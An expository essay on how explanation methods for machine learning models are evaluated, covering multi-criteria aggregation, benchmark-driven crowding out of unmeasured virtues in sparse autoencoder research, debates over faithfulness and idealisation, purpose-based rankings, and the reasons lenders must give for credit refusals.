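Researchers who combine metrics for explanations usually use a weighted formula. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) explain the same prediction with three methods, LIME, SHAP and Anchor (which looks for a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction), and score each explanation on complexity, faithfulness and stability. A formula turns each method's three scores into one number. They use this number to weight the method when they merge the three explanations into a new ranking of the features, not to pick the best method.

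They tried eight formulas for the first step and three for the second, and concluded that the best candidates were TOPSIS for the weights and a weighted sum for the merging. TOPSIS measures how close each option is to an imaginary ideal:

1. Divide each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores on that metric, so that all the metrics have similar sizes.
2. Multiply by the weight of the metric. The weights add up to 1.
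3. Construct an ideal option from the best value on each metric and an anti-ideal option from the worst.
4. Measure the straight-line distance from each option to the ideal, *S*⁺, and to the anti-ideal, *S*⁻.
5. Calculate the closeness, *S*⁻/(*S*⁺ + *S*⁻). It is 1 for the ideal and 0 for the anti-ideal.

A weighted sum is simpler. The usual version, which Chatterjee and colleagues also describe, first rescales each score so that the worst option on that metric gets 0 and the best gets 1.

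Both formulas require somebody to choose the weights, and both adjust the scores according to which options are in the comparison. The second feature is easy to overlook. Take the refused applicant's three explanations again, with scores for faithfulness and simplicity of 8 and 5 for the attribution, 6 and 4 for the surrogate, and 6 and 9 for the counterfactual. Give faithfulness two thirds of the weight. Then add a fourth option, a soothing paragraph with 0 for faithfulness and 4 for simplicity. The attribution and the counterfactual both dominate it, so it ought to be irrelevant to the choice between them. The results are:

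| Formula | Before: attribution | Before: counterfactual | After: attribution | After: counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the original scores | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Weighted sum of rescaled scores | **0.73** | 0.33 | 0.73 | **0.83** |
| TOPSIS | 0.49 | **0.57** | **0.80** | 0.76 |

Adding the useless paragraph reverses the order under both formulas that rescale, but in opposite directions. Without it, the faithfulness scores run only from 6 to 8, so rescaling turns the counterfactual's 6 into a 0. With it, they run from 0 to 8, and the same 6 becomes 0.75. The weighted average of the original scores doesn't have this problem, but it assumes the two scales are already comparable.

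A statement such as "faithfulness counts for two thirds" therefore doesn't mean much on its own. With rescaled scores, it means that moving from the worst faithfulness *in this comparison* to the best is worth twice as much as moving from the worst simplicity to the best. Someone who chose the weight for three explanations should reconsider it when adding a fourth. Reporting results under a range of weights shows how much the weights matter, but it doesn't remove the effect of rescaling.

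Merging the explanations requires further assumptions, such as how many points each rank is worth. Chatterjee and colleagues give a feature 1 point for being ranked first, 1/4 for second and 1/9 for third, then multiply the points from each method by that method's weight and add up the results. Suppose three methods have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the method with weight 0.4 ranks the loan amount first, the loan amount gets at least 0.4 points. If all three methods rank income second, income gets 0.25. The loan amount comes out ahead even if the other two methods rank it low. With 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, income would get 0.5 and could come out ahead.

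Chatterjee and colleagues mainly aim for a merged explanation that is not the worst on any metric. This is a sensible way to avoid bad surprises, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which of the original explanations was best. But an explanation can be mediocre on every metric and still meet this goal. They also test the merged ranking separately for faithfulness, which is necessary because combining three explanations can produce a fourth that none of the methods would have given.

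## How faithfulness and fit come to crowd out other virtues

A formula that combines several metrics can include only the virtues that somebody has measured, so any other virtue has a weight of zero, however much people care about it. If researchers also use the results to decide which methods to develop next, they may neglect some virtues simply because others are easier to measure, which is called crowding out.

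### From a cheap metric to a neglected virtue

Crowding out can happen in four steps:

1. Somebody turns a virtue into a metric that a computer can calculate cheaply.
2. The metric becomes a benchmark, and researchers who propose a new method report its score.
3. Developers train methods to score well, or keep only the versions that do.
4. Other researchers build on the winners, and virtues without a metric drop out of the comparison.

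Faithfulness and fit are easy to measure because testing them requires only the model and some inputs, while testing whether explanations help people requires participants and a realistic task. Unification can be calculated with a formula, but only for explanations that assign probabilities to observations. Nauta and colleagues add that researchers often make only qualitative judgments about how much of a model's reasoning an explanation covers.

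Developers sometimes build the metrics used to evaluate explanations into the methods that produce them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes counterfactual methods that search for an explanation by minimising a formula, which may include criteria such as closeness to the original input. Papers that introduce such methods generally show that the new method beats earlier ones on selected metrics.

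The effect of selection on an unmeasured virtue depends on how that virtue is related to the measured one. If the two tend to improve together, the unmeasured virtue improves as well, and if they are unrelated, it should stay about the same. The danger is greatest when they conflict, because each round of selection then makes the unmeasured virtue worse without anyone noticing.

### Neglect or justified priority

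Faithfulness gets the most attention in machine learning research. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. These figures record what the papers claim and don't measure how good their tests were. When the researchers answered a sample of 25 questions themselves, they agreed with the language model on 88%.

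Faithfulness tests have partly filled a gap in how papers evaluate explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues quote an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one paper in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, such as a few explanations that looked sensible. Measuring faithfulness is clearly better than relying on anecdotes alone.

The counts alone can't show whether researchers neglect the other virtues or have good reason to put faithfulness first. Three kinds of evidence would help to tell:

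- **What researchers do about ties.** Someone who puts faithfulness first still has a reason to prefer the simpler of two equally faithful explanations. If researchers regularly ignore explanations that are just as faithful and better in other ways, the priority of faithfulness doesn't justify it.
- **What happens when costs change.** Suppose somebody invents a cheap test of unification and many papers start to report it, although nobody has made a new argument for its importance. Cost would then be the likely reason for the earlier silence.
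- **Whether anyone else does the work.** A virtue that one group of researchers ignores may get plenty of attention from another.

There is a little evidence of the second and third kinds. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive, though they call this anecdotal. They also note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which their count left out. So the 11% may partly reflect a division of labour, but this division helps only if the people who develop methods use what human-computer interaction researchers learn.

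### Grading four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi looked for neglect more directly. They graded four approaches in mechanistic interpretability by how well each takes account of the virtues on their list. One approach is clustering, which sorts inputs or internal states into groups and treats a typical member as a stand-in for the rest. The others are sparse autoencoders, circuits and Compact Proofs (which turn an explanation into a guarantee of the model's accuracy). Each gets one of three grades on each virtue. In outline, their assessments are:

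| Approach | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Falsifiable; the number of clusters controls simplicity | No causal mechanism; rarely very accurate for a complex model |
| Sparse autoencoders | Falsifiable; tested on new data; one dictionary serves many inputs | Can be ad hoc and easy to vary; no general laws |
| Circuits | Falsifiable; causal; faithful under interventions | Poor unification and co-explanation; no general laws |
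| Compact Proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity together; favour causal explanations | Only a middle grade for general laws; nobody knows how to scale them to much larger models |

They conclude that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. For example, researchers usually look for a circuit for one task at a time, so an explanation gets no credit for unification if it shows that two related tasks share components.

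The complaint that simplicity is neglected is more surprising, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that accuracy and simplicity are the main things people measure in sparse autoencoders. But under their grading scheme, a method gets the top grade for simplicity only if it rewards short descriptions or short programs, and methods that count entities get the middle grade. So simplicity is "neglected" partly in the sense that researchers measure it in a way Ayonrinde and Jaburi think is weak.

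Ayonrinde and Jaburi assigned the grades themselves, and they don't report that anyone else applied the scheme independently. They have also worked on some of the methods they grade. Ayonrinde helped to develop the autoencoders that use description length, and Jaburi co-authored the work that applied Compact Proofs to group multiplication. The grades may still be right, but it would be useful to know whether researchers who work on circuits would give the same ones.

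### How a sparse autoencoder gets its score

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case of the whole process, because the same two quantities have served as the training target and as the main test. In the standard version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAEBench*, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᶠ|.

The first term is the squared distance between the layer's numbers *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*. The second adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its weight. Neither term measures whether anyone can understand the features.

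Researchers then compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct *h* for a given number of active features. One common measure, which requires no labeled data, is how much of the language model's performance remains when the reconstruction replaces *h*. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 if *h* is set to zero, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2), or 95%, of the performance lost by setting *h* to zero.

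According to Karvonen and colleagues, most improvements to sparse autoencoders targeted this trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Papers usually presented their results on this trade-off as the main ones, while their results on interpretability were often inconclusive or secondary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) writes that researchers justify small design changes by their scores on such metrics, and that later work builds on whichever version scored best.

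A better score can come with a worse explanation. Suppose one feature stands for "mammal" and another for "pig", and every text about pigs activates both. The autoencoder can activate one fewer feature on these texts if the "pig" feature also carries the information about mammals and the "mammal" feature activates only for other mammals. The reconstruction is just as good with fewer active features, so the score improves. But an investigator who looks at the restricted feature will probably still label it "mammal" and be wrong about pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that works for 95% of them and fails on an arbitrary 5%.

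### Replacing sparsity with description length

Ayonrinde's alternative, in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), counts the bits needed to describe the active features, not just the features themselves. Take two dictionaries of different sizes, and a simple code that spends 8 bits on how strongly each active feature fires and treats all features as equally likely:

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
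|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 4,096 | 1,048,576 |
| Active features per input | 40 | 36 |
| Bits to pick out one feature | 12 | 20 |
| Total description length | 40 × (12 + 8) = 800 | 36 × (20 + 8) = 1,008 |

When two dictionaries give equally good reconstructions, sparsity favours the larger one, while description length favours the smaller. As an extreme case, Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features, one for every possible state of the layer, could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active feature and teach us nothing. Description length rules out this autoencoder because picking one feature from an unlimited dictionary takes unlimited bits.

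The change shows that the scoring had always included simplicity, but used a convenient measure of it in place of better ones. Even after the change, some features help to reconstruct *h* but hardly affect what the model does next, so one could alter them freely without making the explanation fit the model's behaviour any worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it is still an open question how to ensure that features matter causally. Good reconstruction means closely fitting a list of numbers, and pursuing it can crowd out faithfulness to the computation as well as the other virtues.

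### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the usual scores predict anything else. They trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types and evaluated them on eight metrics. Besides reconstruction and automatic labelling, these included:

- **Sparse probing:** can a few features, or just one, detect a concept such as sentiment?
- **Absorption:** how often does a feature miss cases that it should cover?
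- **RAVEL:** can changing some features make the model believe that Paris is in Japan, while it still knows that people there speak French?
- **Spurious correlation removal:** if a classifier of professions has wrongly learned to rely on gender, does deleting the gender features fix it?
- **Targeted probe perturbation:** does deleting the features for one category damage the detection of that category and no other?
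- **Unlearning:** can deactivating features remove dangerous biological knowledge and leave other knowledge intact?

Matryoshka autoencoders learn general and specific features at the same time. At the usual levels of sparsity, they were somewhat worse than the leading types at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL and the two tests that delete features for a gender or category. Someone who looked only at reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected them.

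Larger dictionaries had a similar effect. They generally improved reconstruction and the scores for automatic labels, but most types of autoencoder, with the exception of Matryoshka autoencoders, got worse at keeping concepts separate. Researchers who used only the first two measures would have concluded that larger dictionaries were simply better.

These results don't show that Matryoshka autoencoders are better overall. They led on five tests, but not on unlearning, which is probably the most practical one. Their advantage at removing spurious correlations also disappeared in a smaller language model. Karvonen and colleagues decline to merge the metrics into one score, because users have different priorities and the metrics differ in scale and noise.

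Chanin's audit weakens the result further. He built artificial data with known features, trained 35 autoencoders on it, and compared each metric with how well the autoencoders had recovered the features. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of the 35 scored better than a perfect autoencoder that he also tested. This metric's correlation with true quality was 0.65 when it deleted 10 features, but −0.31 when it deleted 50. Karvonen and colleagues' main results use 20. Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with true quality at 10 deletions. At 500 deletions, scores on both metrics got worse as autoencoders for a real language model were trained longer.

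That removes, or at least casts doubt on, two of the five metrics in the case for Matryoshka autoencoders. Sparse probing did track true quality fairly well. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL this way because it requires a real language model, and he left out absorption because it tests for one particular failure. So the finding that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good results on other metrics still has support, but less than it first appeared to.

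The audit also gives researchers a good reason to rely on reconstruction. Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times each and compared them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics distinguished the versions with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. A researcher who wants to know whether a small change helped will naturally use a metric that gives clear results.

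But as Chanin points out, a metric could be perfectly repeatable and still measure something other than quality. So researchers may seem indifferent to the other virtues partly because they lack good ways to measure them, and telling them to care more won't fix that. Even SAEBench can leave out a virtue. It explored an evaluation based on description length, but none of its eight metrics uses description length.

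### The case for putting faithfulness first

Someone could accept all of this and still think that faithfulness deserves its priority:

1. People use an explanation to form beliefs about a model, and they act on those beliefs.
2. If the explanation is unfaithful, some of the beliefs will be false.
3. Simplicity and plausibility make people more likely to accept an explanation, but they don't correct its errors.
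4. Therefore, an unfaithful explanation misleads people however simple it is, and its other virtues can make the harm worse.

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that an income of $42,000 would have been enough. This explanation is short, clear and easy to act on, but if it is false, the applicant may spend a year getting a better job and be refused again. A long, confusing explanation with the same error would have done less damage, because fewer people would have acted on it.

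Even if all the virtues mattered equally, researchers would also have a good practical reason to spend more effort on testing faithfulness. The applicant can see whether an explanation is short and whether they understand it, but not whether it is faithful. This could justify much of the gap between 56% and 11%, although people can also be wrong about whether an explanation has helped them.

This is a strong argument for requiring faithfulness, but a weaker one for always wanting more of it. The applicant needs the $42,000 figure to be correct. A second explanation that is also correct about applicants with ten times their income doesn't help them, and they are worse off if it is much longer. Moshkovitz and colleagues take roughly this view. They consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but rarely sufficient, and say it may be unnecessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely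 on a particular output.

The argument also supports faithfulness itself rather than any particular metric used to measure it. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes experiments by Guidotti, who warned against judging explanations by how well they match a model's predictions. Some rule-producing methods failed to find all the features in the true conditions when there were many. Two sets of rules can make nearly the same predictions for different reasons.

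### Explanations that are false on purpose

Some philosophers deny that an explanation has to be strictly accurate. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher compares simplified explanations of AI systems to idealised models in science. Physicists explain the behaviour of a gas by treating its molecules as points that don't attract each other. This assumption is false, but it helps people understand why the pressure rises when the gas has less room. Fleisher argues that a simpler surrogate model can likewise give people genuine understanding of an AI system, even though the two work quite differently.

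In *SIDEs* (2024), Emily Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone doesn't make an explanation bad, but asks for a way to separate good idealisations from deceptive ones. She finds that leading attribution and counterfactual methods don't yet qualify as good idealisations. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, report that philosophers disagree about what idealisations are but agree that accuracy can't fully account for their value.

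A defender of faithfulness can reply that good idealisations are accurate about the things that matter. The gas model is wrong about the size of molecules but right about pressure. The disagreement is then about which errors matter, which depends on what the explanation is for. The surrogate with 2 rules, for example, disagrees with the lender's model on 12% of applications. If the errors are scattered among very unusual applications, the surrogate is a reasonable idealisation for an ordinary applicant. If they are concentrated just below the income limit, it misleads the people most likely to act on it. The faithfulness score is 88% in both cases, so maximising it is a poor way to find good idealisations.

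Oh and Jin raise a different problem, about scientists who use explanations of a model to learn about the world. These scientists typically reason that because the model predicts the phenomenon reliably and the explanation is faithful to the model, the explanation reveals how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if the reliability and faithfulness are both perfect.

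In the loan case, the phenomenon to be explained is default. Suppose the model relies heavily on postcodes because people in some areas are more likely to lose their jobs. A faithful explanation will show that postcodes matter to the model. This doesn't show that living at a certain address makes people default, or that they could avoid it by moving. A fuller account of the network would only add detail about how it uses postcodes. To learn what causes default, someone has to look outside the model, for example to economic theory, employment data or an experiment.

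Oh and Jin deny only that a faithful explanation can establish a mechanism on its own. They accept that it can suggest hypotheses worth testing, and, for predictions, they accept the obvious objection that a reliable model must have captured something real. Their argument doesn't count against putting faithfulness first when the aim is to understand the model. But it shows where extra faithfulness stops helping scientists with the wider aim, who then need other virtues, such as consistency with accepted theories and success with new observations.

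### When simplicity or plausibility wins instead

Simplicity can also crowd out faithfulness and fit, because people like simple explanations. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked participants to diagnose aliens with two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both symptoms, or two diseases had caused one each. When nothing else favoured either answer, people preferred the single disease.

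That preference is often sensible, since two rare diseases at once are usually less likely than one. But suppose, using invented figures, that the single disease affects 1 in 1,000 aliens and each of the others independently affects 1 in 20. The probability of having both of the others is 1 in 400, so two diseases are 2.5 times as likely as one. Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionately strong probabilistic evidence before they gave up the simpler explanation. Those who chose it when it was unlikely also tended to overestimate how common the single disease was. People could overcome the preference when the information about probabilities was unambiguous.

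These results may not hold for explanations of AI models, but they suggest that people may give a short surrogate more credit than its accuracy deserves. They also suggest that stating clearly how often the surrogate is wrong could help correct this.

Plausibility is a greater danger because people often judge explanations by it. Of the practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 44% checked explanations against expert knowledge, the most common check. About 24% either didn't evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. The main standard may therefore be faithfulness in conference papers and plausibility in practice.

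*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network had recognised animals in photographs. One method won with 1,045 points, against 763 and 643. But people's choices were related to the features they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a zebra's stripes. If the network had instead relied on the grass in the background, the most faithful explanation might well have lost.

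Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, combine good fit with fluent text. One copy of a language model turns an internal state into a short English description, and another copy tries to recover the state from the description. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this procedure tests whether a description identifies the state, not whether it is true. In principle, the first copy could write "Paris" for every state that concerns cheese if the second had learned the code.

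The developers train the first copy on ordinary summaries and penalise it for straying too far from their style. This keeps the descriptions readable and makes strange codes less likely, but it doesn't check whether the descriptions are true. Šekrst and Geld's objection is about what the training guarantees, and the descriptions often do contain real information. In one test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used the difference to alter the model's internal state. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. Anthropic says it looks for themes instead of trusting single claims and confirms findings with other methods, but a reader who sees only the fluent text may not take the same care.

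### Whether usefulness is next

Some researchers are dissatisfied with reconstruction scores and so judge explanations by their usefulness, an approach that Joshi and colleagues call "pragmatic interpretability". Usefulness already affects what gets funded and studied. Chanin cites a 2025 report by a team at Google DeepMind that gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks. He also cites findings that sparse autoencoders are worse than ordinary statistical classifiers at detecting concepts and worse than prompting at steering a model.

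It is too early to say that usefulness has become dominant. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 76% of papers showed or discussed some practical effect of explanations, but a paper could be counted for discussing an effect without testing it. The papers also date from 2023 and 2024, before much of this shift. Repeating the count would show whether tests on practical tasks have started to replace tests of faithfulness or are used alongside them.

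Usefulness could crowd out other virtues by the same four steps. Tasks that a computer can run without people are the easiest to score, so usefulness to programs may get far more attention than usefulness to loan applicants. This can lead to bad choices. In Chanin's audit, anyone who selected autoencoders by their scores on the two failed metrics at 500 deletions would have preferred those with less training.

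Some benefits of an explanation are also hard to state as a task in advance. A sparse autoencoder might reveal a concept that nobody was looking for, such as a reason why a lender's model refuses certain applicants, whereas an ordinary classifier can detect only concepts that somebody has already thought of and labelled. If researchers compare the two only on known concepts, the classifier may deserve to win every time, but the comparison will leave out a good reason for wanting the autoencoder.

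## How to evaluate explanation methods without a single ranking

A lender can compare explanation methods systematically without merging all their virtues into one score. The procedure below brings in weights late, so that they affect only the comparisons that nothing else can settle:

1. State what the explanations claim about the model, who will use them and for what purpose.
2. Set a minimum for each virtue that the purpose makes indispensable, and reject any method that falls below it.
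3. Score the remaining methods on each virtue separately.
4. Discard any method that another one dominates.
5. Work out which weights would put each surviving method first.
6. Report those weights, along with anything that stays undecided.

### What justifies each step

The claim and the purpose come first because the right test of faithfulness depends on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues' checklist for researchers starts in the same place. In their checklist, a paper should define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that matches the goal, describe a concrete use, and try the explanations out with users in that setting. They say earlier research has met each criterion, though perhaps no single paper has met all five.

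The purpose also determines which virtues to score. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, for example, giving priority to robustness in a regulatory audit and to fast computation when a developer is debugging interactively. They want researchers to test such judgments by checking whether a property like stability predicts how well people do the task. If shorter surrogates don't help applicants, the lender has little reason to score length.

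Minimum requirements rule out explanations with failures that other virtues can't make up for. A counterfactual can describe the model perfectly and still be useless because the applicant would have to be younger. In a weighted sum, good scores elsewhere could outweigh this failure. The lender should base each minimum on what happens when an explanation falls short of it. For instance, if applicants lose a year by acting on a wrong figure, the lender can ask how often it would accept that outcome.

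Separate scores let readers with other priorities reuse the results. They also show whether one method dominates another, meaning that it is better on every virtue. Checking for dominance needs neither weights nor a common scale, because the result holds under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. But the list of virtues must be complete, since the dominated method may be better in a way nobody scored. The differences must also be real. If one method leads on every virtue by less than the measurement error, the lender should keep both.

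The last two steps are there because a range of weights can be enough to choose a method. If one method ranks first throughout the range that suits the purpose, the lender can choose it without settling on exact weights.

### Four methods, two survivors

Suppose the lender wants one method for explaining refusals to applicants, and has scored four candidates from 0 to 1. (The scores are invented.)

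| Method | Faithfulness | Simplicity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The lender requires a faithfulness of at least 0.60, which rules out D. B is better than C on all three virtues, which rules out C as well. That leaves A, which is more faithful, and B, which is simpler and more robust.

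Let *w* be the weight on faithfulness, and split the rest equally between the other two virtues. The totals are:

A: 0.90*w* + 0.45(1 − *w*)

B: 0.75*w* + 0.70(1 − *w*)

A wins if 0.15*w* is greater than 0.25(1 − *w*), which means that *w* has to be above 0.625.

The equal split is a choice too. If all the remaining weight goes to robustness, where B is only 0.10 ahead, A wins when *w* is above 0.40. If it all goes to simplicity, where B is 0.40 ahead, A wins only when *w* is above 0.73. So the lender can report that B wins whenever faithfulness has less than 40% of the weight and A wins whenever it has more than 73%. Between those figures, the answer depends on how much simplicity matters compared with robustness.

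The choice of minimum for faithfulness matters less than one might expect, because any value above 0.40 and up to 0.75 leaves A and B as the last two. At 0.80 only A passes, so the lender needs no weights. Without a minimum, D remains a candidate, and under the equal split it wins whenever *w* is below 0.39. Giving all three virtues the same weight would therefore select D, the least faithful of the four methods.

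Rescaling the scores also changes the result. If the lender stretches each virtue's scores to run from 0 to 1, as the usual weighted sum does, the weight at which A overtakes B depends on which methods are still in the comparison:

| Methods included in the rescaling | A beats B if *w* is above |
|---|---|
| None (original scores) | 0.625 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.613 |
| A, B and C | 0.571 |
| A and B | 0.500 |

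At a weight of 0.60, B wins if the lender rescales before removing D, and A wins if it rescales afterwards. The lender can avoid the problem by defining the ends of each scale without reference to the candidates. For example, an explanation could get 0 for simplicity if applicants need an hour to read it and 1 if they need less than a minute.

Weighted sums can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose a fifth method, E, scores 0.80, 0.45 and 0.65. Neither A nor B dominates it, because it is more faithful than B and simpler than A. But no set of weights ranks it first, because a mixture of one third of A's scores and two thirds of B's gives 0.80, 0.57 and 0.67, which is at least as good as E on every virtue. Under any weights, either A or B scores at least as high as that mixture. If the lender required at least 0.78 for faithfulness and 0.40 for simplicity, however, E would be the only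 method to meet both requirements. A report should therefore include methods like E even though no weighting ranks them first.

### A rubric with three grades

Ayonrinde and Jaburi graded four approaches in mechanistic interpretability with a rubric that covers part of this procedure. For each of 14 virtues, it describes what earns a high, middle or low grade, except that falsifiability has no middle grade. For fruitfulness, a method gets the high grade if it rewards explanations that predict new phenomena even on test data chosen to make them fail, the middle grade if the new data only resemble the old, and the low grade if it has no separate test data.

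They require an explanation to describe a causal mechanism and be falsifiable. The three virtues they consider most important (simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary) are for choosing between explanations that meet both requirements.

When Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the rubric to the trace of every calculation in a network, the trace does well on seven virtues, including both essential ones, and badly on the other seven. On their account, the trace is a bad explanation because it fails on all three of the most important virtues, although simply counting virtues would give a tie.

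The markers don't help if one explanation is simpler and another is more fruitful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi let researchers make such trade-offs according to what they need the explanation for. Where accuracy conflicts with simplicity, they suggest looking for a good balance on the Pareto frontier, the set of explanations for which any more accurate alternative is less simple and any simpler one is less accurate.

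Grades this coarse can make one method seem to dominate another when the underlying scores show no dominance. Suppose the high grade starts at 0.70 and the middle grade at 0.40. In the lender's example, B gets three high grades, while A gets high for faithfulness, low for simplicity and middle for robustness. B now seems to dominate A, because both get the same grade for faithfulness even though A scores higher. If the high grade starts at 0.80 instead, B gets three middle grades and neither method dominates.

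The rubric also mostly grades how a method treats a virtue, for instance whether it rewards short explanations. A method that does so can still return a long explanation for a particular network. So the rubric helps find virtues that a method ignores, but choosing between two explanations requires scoring the explanations themselves.

### A separate ranking for each purpose

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, go further in tying evaluation to purpose. They rank explanations by what people achieve with them, and they define a different ranking for each purpose. For an explanation *E* and a purpose *p*, the score is

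*M*ₚ(*E*) = 𝔼[φ],

where φ measures the result after somebody has used the explanation, and the average is over pairs of a person and an AI system. One explanation ranks at least as high as another for purpose *p* if its *M*ₚ is at least as large. They discuss five purposes:

| Purpose | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Improving a model | How well the model performs after a developer has used the explanation to change it |
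| Teaching | How well a person then performs alone |
| Calibrating reliance | How well the person and the AI system perform together |
| Recommending actions | Whether people follow the advice, multiplied by the benefit if they do |
| Increasing engagement | How much people use the system |

Each purpose has a complete ranking, because each score is a single number, but nothing combines the five rankings into one.

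For recommended actions, the purpose even supplies a rule for combining two qualities. Suppose 80% of refused applicants would follow an easy recommendation worth $1,000 to each of them, and 30% would follow a demanding one worth $3,000. The average benefit per applicant is $800 for the first and $900 for the second, so the demanding recommendation ranks higher. Nobody had to choose a weight for persuasiveness. (Somebody did have to decide that a dollar counts the same for every applicant.)

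Some purposes still need a minimum for faithfulness. If an explanation gives applicants a false target, they gain nothing by reaching it, so its score for recommended actions goes down. The score for engagement doesn't penalize falsehood, so an appealing but false explanation could rank first. Naming a purpose also leaves choices open, because a developer could improve a model by making it more accurate, more robust or fairer, and each aim could produce a different ranking.

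Because studies with people are expensive, Kenny and colleagues tested whether language models that also accept images could stand in for human participants. They adapted five published studies, one for each purpose, and gave them to 14 models. In the original study on teaching, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. Those who saw counterfactuals got 63.6% right on new cases, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for no explanation. For the models, Kenny and colleagues replaced the blood alcohol data with invented data, because the models' training data probably covered the real formula.

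They compared rankings because they expected the models' raw scores to be wrong. Two inaccurate thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. In the same way, a language model will rank two explanations in the same order as people do if its errors on them differ by less than the gap between their average human scores. For counterfactual and causal explanations that gap was only 2.2 percentage points, so a small difference in errors could reverse the order.

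Across all models and studies, the average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65. By study, the average was lowest for willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal, at 0.51, and highest for film recommendations, at 0.76. GPT-5 mini did best overall, at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B did worst, at 0.31.

For any single model, these figures are less impressive than they look. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random order of three items has a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. The averages for those studies, between 0.57 and 0.71, are better evidence because random orders would average zero. However, models with similar training may make the same mistakes. In the study on improving a model, two of the Claude models had correlations of −0.50. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to shortlist explanations before testing them with people,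 which seems about right.

The human studies can't show that different purposes rank the same explanations differently, because each study used its own set of explanations. A direct test would evaluate the same methods for all five purposes. But one of the studies suggests that the ranking may depend on more than the purpose. It measured how explanations affected people's reliance on an AI system in two classification tasks. Showing similar examples worked best in both. Highlighting the important features worked worse than giving no explanation in the task with census data, but better in the task with short biographies.

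### The reasons on a refusal notice

When a lender refuses a loan, the law settles some of these choices. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues use these statements of reasons to ask how far a real setting can determine which test of faithfulness is right.

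Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rule sets no number of reasons, but according to the interpretation, more than four are unlikely to help.

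The rule doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons either. The interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB also issued circulars on credit refusals by complex algorithms. In the first, it said that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to these refusals. It withdrew the circulars in 2025, and a 2026 rule removed Regulation B's "effects test", which concerned practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither change affected the duty to give accurate reasons.

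They identify two purposes behind the notices. One is to discourage discrimination, since lenders are less likely to discriminate if they have to state their real reasons. The other is to show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve their applications or correct errors in their records. In terms of the procedure, the law defines what the explanation claims, makes accuracy a minimum requirement, and encourages short notices.

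Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a way to select the reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. It has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved profile as a reference.
3. Calculate how much each factor raises the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment) when it switches from the reference's value to the applicant's, averaged over all possible orders.
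4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

This is a Shapley calculation with a single reference profile, which Nair and colleagues call Baseline Shapley. If the factors don't interact, every order gives the same answer.

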